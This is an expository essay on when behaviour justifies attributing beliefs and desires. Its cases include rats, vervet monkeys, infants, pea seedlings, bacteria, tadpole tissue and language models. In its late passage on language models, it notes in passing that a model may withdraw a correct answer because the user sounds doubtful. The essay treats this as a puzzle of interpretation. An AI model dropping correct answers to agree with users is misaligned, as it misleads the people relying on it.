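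Adams reported in 1982 that this sensitivity could disappear with practice. After 100 rewarded presses, making the food aversive reduced pressing, but after 500 it no longer did. Psychologists usually conclude that the action had become a habit. This loss of sensitivity depends on the procedure, however. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained on two actions with two different rewards still took the reward's value into account after long training.

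Attempts to produce the effect in people have been less successful. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018. In 2022 four laboratories published a joint experiment, registered in advance, that found no overall effect of the amount of training. These results cast doubt on the idea that repetition reliably turns an action into a habit, but they don't undermine the original finding that moderately trained rats take account of what the food is now worth to them.

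Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson used findings of this sort in 1990 to propose two criteria for explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire. The action must depend on the animal's having learned that it brings about the outcome (the belief criterion) and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome (the desire criterion). Lever pressing by moderately trained rats can meet both.

An animal walking towards food may not be acting on a belief, though it looks like an obvious case. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where a food bowl moved away twice as fast as a chick approached it, and came closer if the chick retreated. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, so their approach seemed not to depend on information about whether approaching would get them food.

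Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that failure in such a strange environment doesn't show that an animal has no beliefs in its normal one. This seems right, since people also hold beliefs they find hard to change. But passing Heyes and Dickinson's criteria doesn't establish belief either. Bennett's formula requires only that an animal with a certain goal does what it registers as a way of achieving it. A rat that registers pressing as a way of getting pellets will press less when pellets are no longer its goal. The criteria exclude habit, but they don't distinguish belief from registration.

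A stricter test would be how freely the animal can use the same information. In the 1970s Stich distinguished beliefs from states that carry information but are isolated from most of what a person thinks. An English speaker has presumably stored a lot of information about grammar, which she uses to recognise ungrammatical sentences. Suppose she has stored a certain rule and also believes that, if the rule holds, a famous linguist is mistaken. She will not conclude that the linguist is mistaken, because her ordinary reasoning cannot use the stored rule. If she read the rule in a book and believed it, she could draw the conclusion at once.

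Combination also makes it useful to posit inner states. Suppose an animal can detect a leopard by 10 different signs and has 10 responses that suit different circumstances. Connecting each sign directly to each response would require 10 × 10 = 100 links. If all the signs produced a single state, and that state could lead to any of the responses, 10 + 10 = 20 links would be enough. Bennett similarly argues that much of what an animal perceives has no immediate effect on its behaviour but changes how it responds to something later, and that describing this with separate rules for each input would produce an enormous clutter.

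Bennett is less sure that the animal needs a single state corresponding to the belief. He would sometimes be inclined to attribute the belief even if a researcher found thousands of connected mechanisms in the animal's brain, none of them responsible for the whole pattern.

Belief most plausibly adds free combination, the capacity of a state to combine with different goals and other beliefs, but this capacity comes in degrees. A chickadee can use a memory both to avoid full holes and to seek them out. A rat can combine what it knows about a lever with a change in its appetite, and a person can combine a belief about cake with almost anything else she believes. None of these differences marks an obvious point where registration becomes belief.

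### What a vervet monkey wants when it calls

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported playing recordings of these calls to wild vervets in Kenya when no predator was present. Monkeys on the ground tended to run into the trees when they heard the leopard call. Monkeys tended to look up when they heard the eagle call and down when they heard the snake call. Changing the length or loudness of the recordings did not remove these differences, so the monkeys were not just responding to how alarmed the caller sounded.

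A later experiment makes it less likely that the three responses are just three reflexes. Vervets have two calls that sound different but both signal the approach of another group. Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's version of the first call when no other group was around. The listeners came to ignore it and then paid less attention to the same monkey's version of the second call. But ignoring a monkey's leopard call did not make them ignore its eagle call. The listeners apparently grouped calls by what each was evidence of and kept track of who was unreliable. Both abilities require much more than a reflex, though registration could account for them.

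All of these experiments tested the listeners, but Bennett's question is about the caller. He asks whether a monkey that calls wants the others to climb a tree or to believe that a leopard is nearby. He thinks the second explanation is justified only if no simpler description covers all the situations in which the monkey calls.

Calls to monkeys already in trees don't settle the matter, because the caller might want its companions to *be* in a tree, whether by climbing one or staying there. Bennett argues that through most of history people have known that one thing leads to another without knowing why, and that other animals could do the same. This is his reply to the argument that the caller must have some idea of why the call works, most likely that it changes what the others believe.

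Bennett's case for the richer desire depends on listeners responding in many suitable ways, and it appeals to simplicity. A caller that wanted only behaviour would need an implausibly long thought, beginning "run if you are here, freeze if you are there". It would be simpler for the caller to want the others to act as if a predator were nearby.

Bennett then finds a flaw in his own argument. All the responses have the same result: nobody gets eaten. The caller might have learned only that its companions survive when it calls, and call because it wants them to survive. To avoid this, he replaces the predator with an imaginary object, a "Quark", that animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If a call about a Quark led to all of these activities, they would have no single result that the caller could want instead of the belief.

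Bennett doubts that researchers will ever have such evidence about a nonhuman animal, although he found some observations of chimpanzees suggestive. He also noticed that his argument from simplicity assumes that something inside the monkey makes the same simplification as the researcher. Otherwise, a thought about beliefs may be simpler for the researcher to write down, but it doesn't help the monkey. The psychologist David Premack made the same assumption about apes when he remarked that an ape could only be a mentalist, because it isn't intelligent enough to be a behaviourist.

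Experiments on what callers know about their audience have given mixed results. Cheney and Seyfarth reported in 1990 that macaque mothers who had seen food or a threat did not call more when their offspring were unaware of it. Catherine Crockford and colleagues put model snakes in the path of wild chimpanzees and reported in 2012 that the chimpanzees called more when companions had not seen the snake or heard earlier calls. This suggests that chimpanzees track what others have encountered. The result doesn't meet Bennett's standard for wanting to produce a belief, because a chimpanzee might have learned only that companions who have not encountered a snake are likely to tread on it.

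Understanding what a belief is seems to be an additional ability rather than a condition for having beliefs. Davidson argued that it is a condition, which would mean that few animals have beliefs. In his example, a man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket empties it and is surprised to find none. Davidson held that this kind of surprise involves realising that one's earlier belief was false, and that nobody can have beliefs without being capable of such surprise. However, many three-year-olds make systematic mistakes about other people's false beliefs, and it would be odd to conclude that a three-year-old doesn't believe there is milk in her cup.

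### Predicting a circle without giving it a mind

Someone watching an animal may be able to explain its action without attributing a belief to it, even if it has one. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argue that infants can understand actions by relating them to a goal and the physical situation, which they call taking the teleological stance. An observer taking this stance treats an action as directed at an outcome if it is an efficient way to produce that outcome in the circumstances. For example, the observer can explain that an animal crossed a road to get to the other side, without mentioning anything in its head.

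The idea developed out of an experiment that Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) interpreted differently in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle and touched a large circle. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely says that once the infants were used to the scene, they saw it without the rectangle. The small circle sometimes made the same jump through empty space and sometimes went straight to the large one. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new.

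A control group saw the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants later looked equally long at both paths, so the first group's response was not just a preference for watching jumps. The 1995 paper concluded that the infants had taken the intentional stance towards the circle and judged whether its action was rational.

Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, thought this was far too much to conclude. In their view, the infants attributed a goal to the circle and expected it to be able to adjust its movements. If a black ball keeps heading for a red ball and the red ball moves, an infant should expect the black ball to change direction. The infant can expect this without thinking that the black ball is rational or believes anything.

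They also argued that if only rational things could have goals, nothing could pursue a goal irrationally. Someone may walk backwards towards a door, or clean his glasses on the way without looking where he is going, and still be trying to reach it. Finally, they rejected Dennett's view that a creature turns left because it believes this will bring it to its target. They thought most such adjustments followed directly from perceiving a change. As partial evidence, they cited patients with brain damage who could make certain movements but not imagine them. This evidence is weak, since imagining a movement is not the same as believing it will work.

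Gergely and Csibra's teleological stance accepts much of this criticism. It drops the claim that infants must attribute beliefs and desires but keeps the idea that they judge efficiency. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely say that an infant can use her own knowledge of the obstacle and of where the circle ends up, without supposing that the circle represents either. They acknowledge that the experiment can't prove she attributes no mental states.

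Csibra and Gergely argue in *Teleological understanding of actions* that even if infants only expect things to take the shortest path, this expectation already includes a goal, because a path can be the shortest only to a particular place. Infants also seem to regard a detour as better than squeezing through a narrow gap, and fewer steps as better than more. They may even expect a person to make a movement that no human body can make if it looks like the most efficient option, which suggests that they don't rely on detailed knowledge of how bodies move.

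Efficiency also explains the control group's results better than the Premacks' account does. The Premacks say that those infants attributed no goal to the small circle, but admit that no theory predicts which paths lead an infant to attribute one. On Csibra and Gergely's account, the infants attributed no goal because the jump was an inefficient way to reach the large circle.

Infants can apparently use the same idea to fill in what they can't see. Gergely describes an animation in which a large ball follows a small one. The small ball slips through a gap, the large one is too big and goes round, and both leave the screen. To make sense of the detour, an infant has to infer that the large ball is chasing the small one, although she never sees it succeed. In another animation, infants see a jump and infer an obstacle hidden from their view.

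### Reaches at three months

Infants younger than a year also respond to efficiency. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) reports this response at nine months but not at six, and finds that infants don't need to see an object start moving by itself to show it. Later experiments found signs of the response in six-month-olds.

Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested 152 three-month-olds, who were too young to pick things up. In most conditions, the infants first watched a woman reach over a barrier for a ball. The barrier then disappeared, and she reached for the ball either directly or by the same curved path as before. In some videos she picked the ball up, and in others her touch made it light up. These are the average times that the infants spent looking at each reach:

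| What the infants saw | Curved reach | Direct reach |
|---|---|---|
| A gloved hand picks up the ball (20 infants) | 18.0 s | 16.8 s |
| A bare hand picks up the ball (20) | 9.7 s | 8.0 s |
| A touch lights up the ball (20) | 15.4 s | 12.4 s |
| A touch lights up the ball, but the barrier was never in the way (20) | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |
| The ball lights up without a touch (20) | 15.3 s | 16.4 s |
| Repeat: a touch lights up the ball (26) | 12.2 s | 7.8 s |
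| Repeat: the ball lights up without a touch (26) | 11.4 s | 12.9 s |

The infants looked reliably longer at the inefficient reach when the woman's touch lit up the ball, and did so again when the experiment was repeated. The effect disappeared in the videos without a touch, where her hand stopped just two centimetres above the ball and the ball lit up half a second later. The results for picking up the ball were weaker, and those for the gloved and bare hands did not differ reliably. Liu and colleagues suggest that infants this young may find it hard to see how a grasp lifts something.

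These experiments make it unlikely that infants must perform an action themselves before they can see it as directed at a goal. They provide less evidence about how infants represent the goal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the infants may have noticed that an obstacle was missing from a familiar path, rather than expecting the woman to be efficient. The missing obstacle would matter less when she took a new path. In either case, an infant can respond to the change without attributing any belief to the woman.

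### When an observer needs more than the goal

The teleological stance fails when someone acts on false information, because the observer judges efficiency by how things really are. If a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out, going to the cupboard is no longer an efficient way of getting it. Csibra and Gergely say that the observer can still apply her principle of efficiency to a fictional situation in which the chocolate is in the cupboard. She then attributes a representation of that situation to the boy. She can explain pretending in the same way, since a child who drinks from an empty cup is acting sensibly only in the world of the game.

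Csibra and Gergely compare this change with the introduction of imaginary numbers, which allows mathematicians to take the square root of any real number. An observer doesn't have to attribute a true belief every time they explain an ordinary action, just as a mathematician doesn't have to treat every real number as a complex number with an imaginary part of zero. Csibra and Gergely think that even adults usually consider other people's beliefs only when they have reason to suspect that those beliefs don't match reality.

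Attributing a belief also gives the observer a new way to influence what someone does. With the teleological stance alone, she can stop the boy from reaching the cupboard by putting something in his way. If she understands that he has the wrong information, she can tell him where the chocolate is.

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner asked children where a boy in a story of this kind would look. Younger children tended to choose the chocolate's new location, while older ones increasingly chose the place where he had left it. Later experiments measured where infants looked instead of asking them questions. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor who had not seen a toy move reached for it in its new place. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Csibra reported that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first towards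 where an actor with a false belief should search.

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that success in such tasks doesn't show that infants attribute belief-like states. He thinks they may be using an improved teleological stance, in which information limits an agent's means to a goal much as obstacles do. An infant could expect the actor to search where she last saw the toy without supposing that an unobservable state inside her causes this.

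This reading still requires the infant to distinguish what the actor has encountered from what the infant knows. Registration adds this distinction to Bennett's law, so the tasks show at most that an observer needs something like registration. They would show a need for belief only if infants also took account of how the actor identifies the object or reasons about it.

Butterfill and Apperly predicted that someone who tracks only registrations would fail when another person is wrong about an object's identity. In 2013, Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported a test of this using a toy that was red on one side and blue on the other. In their first glances, both children and adults correctly anticipated actions based on a mistake about location, but not actions based on a mistake about identity. The adults could still answer questions about the mistake about identity, so they evidently understood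 more than their first glances showed.

Some of the infant findings have not been replicated. In 2021 Dora Kampis and colleagues, including two of the researchers from the 2007 study, reported the results of repeating that study with 160 two-year-olds in two laboratories. Only about half of the children looked towards the right place, even when the actor had no false belief. The method had failed to get them to anticipate actions, so it couldn't show whether they understood beliefs.

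ManyBabies 2, a project involving many infant laboratories, was designed to test anticipatory looking with an easier contrast, between knowledge and ignorance. Toddlers and adults watch one animated animal chase another through a forked tunnel, and the chaser either knows or doesn't know which way the other has gone. A clear difference in toddlers' looking would not show that they can attribute a false belief, because they could produce it by tracking what the chaser has seen. If adults failed to show the difference, the method would probably be at fault, since adults certainly understand ignorance.

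### Rock, paper, scissors in a brain scanner

Dennett's intentional stance applies equally to people and machines, but many brain-imaging studies of it compared a human opponent with a computer that followed simple rules. Any difference in brain activity might have arisen because the opponent was human or because it had a strategy. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, separated these possibilities. They told 24 adults that they would play rock, paper, scissors against a professional player, a person following a fixed script, an intelligent program that analysed their strategy, and a program following a fixed script. In fact, a program chose every opponent's moves at random.

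A network of brain areas that people use to think about minds was more active when opponents seemed to be choosing their moves than when they were supposedly following a script. The network included the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain on each side. Parts of the network were also active when the same participants read stories about false beliefs. The difference between the two kinds of opponent did not depend on whether participants thought the opponent was human. Human opponents produced additional activity in a smaller part of the network even when they were supposedly following a script, perhaps because people tend to think about human minds even when this can't help them win.

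The experiment therefore separates taking the intentional stance from thinking that one's opponent is human, but not from attributing a mind to the opponent. If anything, the overlap with the false-belief stories suggests that these adults were thinking about their opponents' minds when they took the stance. But a scan can't show what they thought was literally true. A player might think "it expects me to choose rock again" because she is convinced that the program has expectations, or because thinking this way is a convenient way to decide to choose paper.

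## Plants, cells and language models as disputed cases

Researchers who study plants, bacteria and chatbots can often describe what such a system tends to achieve and what information it retains, and test that description, while still disagreeing about whether the system has a mind. The rock, paper, scissors player could likewise choose a move without settling whether the program really expected anything of her. Sometimes a further experiment could narrow the disagreement, for example by showing how many ways the system can use the same information. In other cases, researchers agree about the behaviour and the mechanism but disagree about what counts as belief, or whether anything can be good or bad for the system.

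### Pea seedlings in a maze

*Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known attempt to show that a plant can learn. The researchers kept 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each under a Y-shaped pipe, so that it would grow up the stem of the Y and into one of the arms. Each seedling had three two-hour sessions a day for three days. A fan blew into one arm for the first 90 minutes, and a blue light shone for the last 60. One group always got the light in the same arm as the fan, and the other in the opposite arm. The light changed arms in an irregular order, so only the fan indicated where the light would appear next. Seedlings grow towards blue light without training, but a pilot experiment had found no effect from the fan alone.

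On the fourth day, 26 of the seedlings got the fan but no light. The experimenters placed the fan so that seedlings that had learned its connection with light would grow into one arm, and seedlings that kept growing towards the last light would grow into the other. Of the seedlings trained with fan and light together, 62% grew towards the fan, and of those trained with them apart, 69% grew away from it. The other 19 seedlings, which the experimenters left undisturbed, all grew towards the last light. In a second experiment, on 83 seedlings, the effect appeared only when the plants were trained during their daytime.

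The two percentages represent 8 and 9 seedlings out of 13, or 17 of 26 in total. If each seedling had grown into an arm at random, 17 or more would have ended up in the predicted arm about one time in twelve. The evidence for learning therefore comes mainly from the contrast with the undisturbed seedlings. But the fan might produce this contrast without any learning, by disrupting a seedling's growth towards the last light so that it grows into either arm at random.

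Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, calls this possibility "fan-induced amnesia" and reports a larger experiment with extra controls for it. Some seedlings received the same training with the moving light but were first exposed to the fan on the last day. An observer who took no other part in the experiment judged which way each plant had grown. The table compares seedlings that had the fan on the last day with those that did not. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fan had no effect.

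| Training | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light in the same arm | 13 with fan, 10 without; p = 0.0027 | 61 with fan, 60 without; p = 0.335 |
| Fan and light in opposite arms | 13 with fan, 9 without; p = 0.0017 | 42 with fan, 40 without; p = 0.387 |

Markel found no sign of learning, but the 27 seedlings that had only the moving light also grew towards its last position no more often than chance would explain. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that Pavlov's dogs always salivated at food, and that peas must respond to light just as reliably before they can learn to associate anything with it. They suspect that stray light reached Markel's plants, which stood closer together in a smaller chamber.

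In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) answers that most of the apparent difference in brightness comes from the cameras. Markel finds the original controls more surprising. All of them had earlier been lit from one side, then grew towards a light that had shone from the other side for only an hour. In another species, bending has barely begun after an hour. The replication also used a different variety of pea and lost about 40% of its plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

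Markel accepts that this doesn't rule out learning in peas, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that the original method works as described. When Markel wrote, nobody had published a successful repetition. *Debunking a myth* cites a review that found the same was true of earlier positive results, in a literature that dates mostly from the 1960s. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that the plants associated ultrasound with drought after a single training session, but the evidence is a change in gene activity, not in growth.

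If a better experiment confirmed the original result, it would show that the seedlings had acquired information about where light would appear. That would be a striking discovery, and the mind-neutral description would fit it well. To argue that the seedlings have beliefs, researchers would have to show that they could use the information for something besides growing towards light.

### Whether a plant can be wrong

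There is a case for plant memory even without the peas in the maze. In *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, the plant scientist Anthony Trewavas adopts a broad definition of memory as a record of experience that can modify behaviour. A pea tendril needs both a touch and blue light before it coils, but the light can come up to two hours after the touch. A Venus flytrap closes after two touches to its trigger hairs and begins to digest after five. In *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, Lee explains that the first touch leaves an electrical charge for up to 20 seconds, and a second touch within that time shuts the trap. The charge meets the definition of stored information used for the jay, though it lasts for seconds rather than days.

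A flowering plant can develop from a seed, a cutting, a damaged embryo or a single cell. Trewavas calls this purpose because so many starting points lead to one outcome, and Nagel would have called it plasticity. Trewavas says that purpose in this sense implies no conscious control.

Elsewhere Trewavas goes well beyond neutral vocabulary. He says that a species of knotweed that grows far more root in dry soil has perceived the lack of water and understood what this means, and so meets a dictionary definition of intelligence. His evidence that the plant understands is that its response suits the conditions. Kidneys also respond suitably when they pass less water on a hot day, so by that standard they understand the lack of water too.

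The philosopher Fred Adams demands much more. According to Colaço's *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive* (2022), Adams thinks that cognition turns information into meaning, and that plants only process information, as a garage door's motion detector does. With a co-author, Adams also argues that the chemistry that turns a leaf towards the light doesn't represent the plant's goals, so the plant has no reasons of its own. In effect, he requires conceptual content, a state that presents light *as* something and could be a reason for turning. He adds that a person can wrongly believe they are in the sun, whereas a plant with working sensors cannot be mistaken about sunlight.

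Adams's last claim is doubtful for a plant that stores information. The leaves of the mallow *Lavatera cretica* follow the sun during the day and turn at night to face where it will rise. Lee reports that they keep doing this for several days without sunlight. If somebody turned the pot round in the dark, the leaves would presumably face the wrong way at dawn, even with every sensor working, because the state that guides them was formed on earlier days. The robbed jay is in the same situation, and anyone who says that its stored information is now false has no obvious reason to say anything different about the mallow's.

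Adams's demand for reasons is harder to meet. As far as anyone has shown, the mallow's information about sunrise affects only the position of its leaves. This information resembles the grammatical rule in Stich's example, which a speaker uses to recognise ungrammatical sentences but cannot use in an argument.

In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reject Adams's view that plants are hardwired to respond to the here and now, and hold that plants are literally cognitive agents. Lee describes an experiment on velvetleaf that gives them some support. A plant growing alone spread its roots widely regardless of where the nutrients were. A plant that shared its soil with a competitor kept its roots to a smaller area, and how much smaller depended on where the nutrients were. Root growth evidently depended on information about competitors and nutrients in combination.

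Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, would probably count this as evidence of cognition in a minimal sense. She requires a system to integrate several signals, select flexibly among responses, use information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole organism in ways that no simple stimulus–response rule captures. She says that meeting these criteria is no evidence of consciousness or mental representation. If "cognitive" means only this, a good mind-neutral description is enough to settle whether velvetleaf is cognitive, but not whether it has reasons, which is what Adams was asking.

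### Cognitive words as a guide to research

Colaço thinks that Adams and his opponents often talk past each other, because the opponents are proposing a hypothesis about what cognition might turn out to be, not reporting what everyone means by the word. A false hypothesis can still be worth testing. For decades, some anatomists followed Camillo Golgi in believing that the nervous system was one continuous network. They were wrong, but they learned a great deal about the brain from attempts to test the idea.

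On this view, people who call plants cognitive must look for previously unknown similarities between plants and animals, and should change or drop the concept if they find none. Colaço's best example is anaesthesia. Drugs that immobilise people also immobilise plants, and no single theory explains why such different chemicals work as anaesthetics. Studying plants may help researchers find out what the drugs act on, even if plants are never conscious.

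Lee suggests setting aside the question of whether plants are cognitive and asking which features of cognition they have, and how closely the mechanisms resemble those of animals. He compares the dispute to the one over whether viruses are alive. Someone who learned that they are not would still not know how they resemble living things. He recommends taking a "cognitive stance" towards plants because it suggests what to look for, and thinks it arguably led Gagliano and colleagues to look for associative learning.

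Dennett judges the intentional stance by its predictions, while Lee judges his own stance by the research it prompts. Research can be fruitful even when it starts from a false attribution, so its fruitfulness is not evidence that plants believe or want anything. The vocabulary can also mislead, because a researcher who has decided to look for learning may be slower to test a more mundane explanation, such as a fan disrupting the plants' growth.

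Neither approach shows whether a plant feels anything. Pecere (2026), in *Plant cognition after Darwin*, quotes the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt, who wrote in 1793 that nobody had found nerves in plants, but that this could not settle whether plants were sentient because there was no sure criterion for sentience. Charles Darwin and his son Francis later compared the tip of a root to the brain of a lower animal, while noting that plants have no nerves. On Pecere's reading, they did not mean that plants were literally conscious. Research on plant memory has not supplied the criterion Humboldt lacked, since a plant could store information whether or not it felt anything.

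### How a bacterium compares the present with the past

Biochemists understand the mechanism of memory in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in such detail that attributing beliefs to it would explain little more about its behaviour. The cell swims nearly straight for about a second, then tumbles briefly and ends up pointing in a random new direction. It cannot steer towards food, but it reaches food by tumbling less often while conditions are improving. To do this, it has to compare the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds ago.

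The comparison works as follows:

1. Receptors on the cell bind an attractive chemical, such as the amino acid aspartate. The more they bind, the less active an enzyme called CheA becomes.
2. CheA activates a protein that makes the cell's motors reverse, which causes a tumble. A less active CheA therefore means fewer tumbles.
3. A second enzyme, CheR, slowly adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity again. A third, CheB, removes the tags, and works faster when CheA is more active.

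When the concentration rises, tumbling drops at once and then returns to its usual rate as methyl groups accumulate. The amount of chemical bound to the receptors depends on the present concentration, while the number of methyl groups depends on the concentration over the last few seconds. The tumbling rate depends on the mismatch between them.

A simplified model shows what this memory contains. Let *L* be the natural logarithm of the present concentration, and *M* the logarithm of the concentration that the methyl groups would exactly offset. The methyl groups catch up at a rate proportional to the mismatch:

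dM/dt = (L − M) / τ

where τ is the time they take to adjust. If *L* rises steadily at a rate *r*, the mismatch settles at *r*τ, which means that *M* equals the value *L* had τ seconds earlier. Suppose the concentration doubles with every millimetre, the cell swims straight up the slope at 20 micrometres a second, and τ is 4 seconds. Doubling then takes 50 seconds, and the present concentration is about 6% higher than the one recorded in the methyl groups. If the cell reaches a level area, the mismatch falls to 37% of its earlier value in 4 seconds and to 5% in 12. Real cells take longer to adjust to large changes.

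In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria compare chemical concentrations over time. They quickly mixed a relative of *E. coli* into a solution with more of an attractive chemical. The cells briefly swam with few tumbles, as they would when approaching food, even though the concentration was the same everywhere in the solution. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall and colleagues found that *E. coli* in effect compares the concentration over the last second with that over the three seconds before it. Mutants without the enzyme CheR hardly ever tumble, and mutants without the enzyme CheB tumble almost all the time.

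"Memory" here means only stored information, as it did for the jay. The cell doesn't recall anything, and it overwrites the record within seconds. Unlike a chickadee's memory of a seed, the record has essentially one use, making tumbles more or less likely.

It is also uncertain what goal *E. coli* has. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that it gathers around some chemicals it cannot use as food, so we can say either that it seeks food and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it seeks those chemicals themselves. Bennett would probably doubt that it seeks anything. Its different receptors all act through CheA, and one generalisation about the mismatch covers its runs towards every attractant, so it seems to fail the unity condition for the same reason as a thermostat. Attributing a goal to the bacterium adds little to the chemical explanation, although the information it stores explains a good deal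 about it.

### Cells as agents with agendas

Many biologists nevertheless find it useful to talk about the goals of cells. In *Cognition All the Way Down*, a 2020 essay for the magazine Aeon, the biologist Michael Levin and Dennett urge readers to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones". Their reason is practical, since someone who wants a damaged body to regrow an organ cannot direct every molecule but might find a signal that changes what the cells are working towards together.

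In 2012 Levin and two colleagues reported disturbing the development of frog embryos so that the tadpoles had misshapen faces. Over the following months, the jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal shapes and positions, some by routes they do not take in ordinary development. A biologist who thought of the tissue as tending towards a normal face would have predicted this correction, whereas one who knew only the usual sequence of movements would have predicted that the faces would stay misshapen.

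Critics object that the wording claims too much, because an agenda is normally a list of things somebody means to do, and nobody has shown that a jaw has one. Colaço reports a related objection by the plant scientist Richard Firn, who argued that terms such as "cognition" apply to whole individuals, so they must mean something else when biologists apply them to parts. In Dennett's terms, such wording takes out a "loan of intelligence", meaning that it assumes an intelligence that still has to be explained. Biochemists have explained most of what was assumed about the bacterium, but not what "agenda" assumes about the tadpole's face. Until they do, the word offers a prediction about the face but leaves the explanation to be supplied later.

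Adding "unthinking" makes the phrase more modest but not neutral. "Agenda" suggests that the cells represent what they are going to do, and "unthinking" means that they don't think. A biologist could avoid both claims by saying that the tissue tends to reach a normal shape from many abnormal ones, which would predict the same jaw movements. Levin and Dennett could reply that their wording is more likely to make a biologist look for the signals that set the target, which would be Lee's kind of reason for using it.

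### Quasi-beliefs

A language model is a network trained to predict text, and companies usually train it further to give helpful answers. Unlike a jay, it can answer a question about what it believes, but its answer may only echo what people have written about their beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system *quasi-believes* something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it, and he defines quasi-desire in the same way. He can apply these terms to a language model without first deciding whether it has a mind.

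Suppose a language model is helping someone plan an evening. It says that the last train leaves at ten, suggests an early table at a restaurant, and warns her against ordering dessert. We can interpret it as believing that the last train leaves at ten and wanting her to catch it. That is enough for it to have a quasi-belief and a quasi-desire, whether or not it has real beliefs and desires.

Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief keeps most of Dennett's method but drops his claim that being interpretable in this way is all there is to believing. Block's lookup-table machine would also have quasi-beliefs under this definition. The definition is more specific about content than the mind-neutral stance, since a quasi-belief is always a quasi-belief *that* something is so, but it also leaves open whether the system has a mind.

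One objection is that language models are too unstable to interpret. The same model may give different answers to two wordings of one question, or withdraw a correct answer because the user sounds doubtful. If no set of beliefs and desires fits what it does, it doesn't even have quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies that people are inconsistent too, and that current systems behave coherently enough for a good deal of interpretation to succeed. He also thinks we are talking to something more like a thread that runs through one conversation than to the underlying model, which takes part in a huge number of conversations at once. If the system gives different departure times in two conversations, it need not be contradicting itself, any more than two people who disagree are.

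The reply is reasonable, but it means that quasi-belief comes in degrees and varies by subject. If a model says that the train leaves at ten in 19 out of 20 wordings of the question, and plans accordingly, there is good reason to attribute that quasi-belief to it. If it says so in only 11, there is little reason to. A model that changes its answer when a user doubts it raises a different problem, which Bennett noticed in animals. It may have changed its quasi-belief about the train, or it may have kept the quasi-belief and quasi-want to agree with the user. We could distinguish these by looking at what the model does when agreement is not at stake, such as what time it books the taxi to the station.

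### What the networks represent and what they do

A realist about inner causes will want to know what produces the interpretable behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein look for inner representations and stable dispositions to act in language models. They argue that the models satisfy the main conditions of several theories of representation, including informational theories and teleosemantics, but find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

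An experiment with the board game Othello is a good example of evidence for inner representations. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same type as a language model on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a second, simpler network to read the position from the first one's internal activity. It misread fewer than 2% of the squares, compared with about a quarter when the first network was untrained. The researchers also altered the activity to correspond to a different position, and the first network then predicted moves that were mostly legal in that position.

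The alteration matters because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Here, the state that varied with the board also affected the choice of move, even when it no longer matched the game. A lookup table of complete games would have no such state to alter. But the network could use its information only to predict moves, and in this respect it resembles the mallow more than the chickadee.

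Researchers have had more trouble finding a state in a large model that works like belief in general. Some had trained detectors to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treated a sentence as true. In 2023, Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two such methods and found that the detectors could fail when "not" was added to a sentence. They concluded that these methods did not measure belief, but left open whether the models had beliefs.

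The evidence about dispositions to act is similarly mixed. Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play repeated games in which each player's reward depended on both players' choices. In one game, the two players preferred different outcomes but did best by coordinating, and the other player alternated between its own favourite and GPT-4's. GPT-4 could predict the other player's next move but kept choosing its own favourite. When the researchers had it state its prediction before each move, it coordinated much better.

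In that game, the model had the information but did not use it to choose a move until something in the conversation prompted it to. People can do this too, as when Stich's astronaut forgets about the asteroid. Results for a 2023 model are also a poor guide to what later models can do. The experiment's design is still useful for testing them, because it can show whether a system uses the information in its answers when it makes choices.

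### Roles and contexts

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a conversation with a language model is best understood as role-play. They use the example of twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. When the model is the player who thinks of an object, it says that it has done so and answers each question. If the user gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits them equally well. The model seems never to have had a particular object in mind, although it gave every answer as a player with an object in mind would have.

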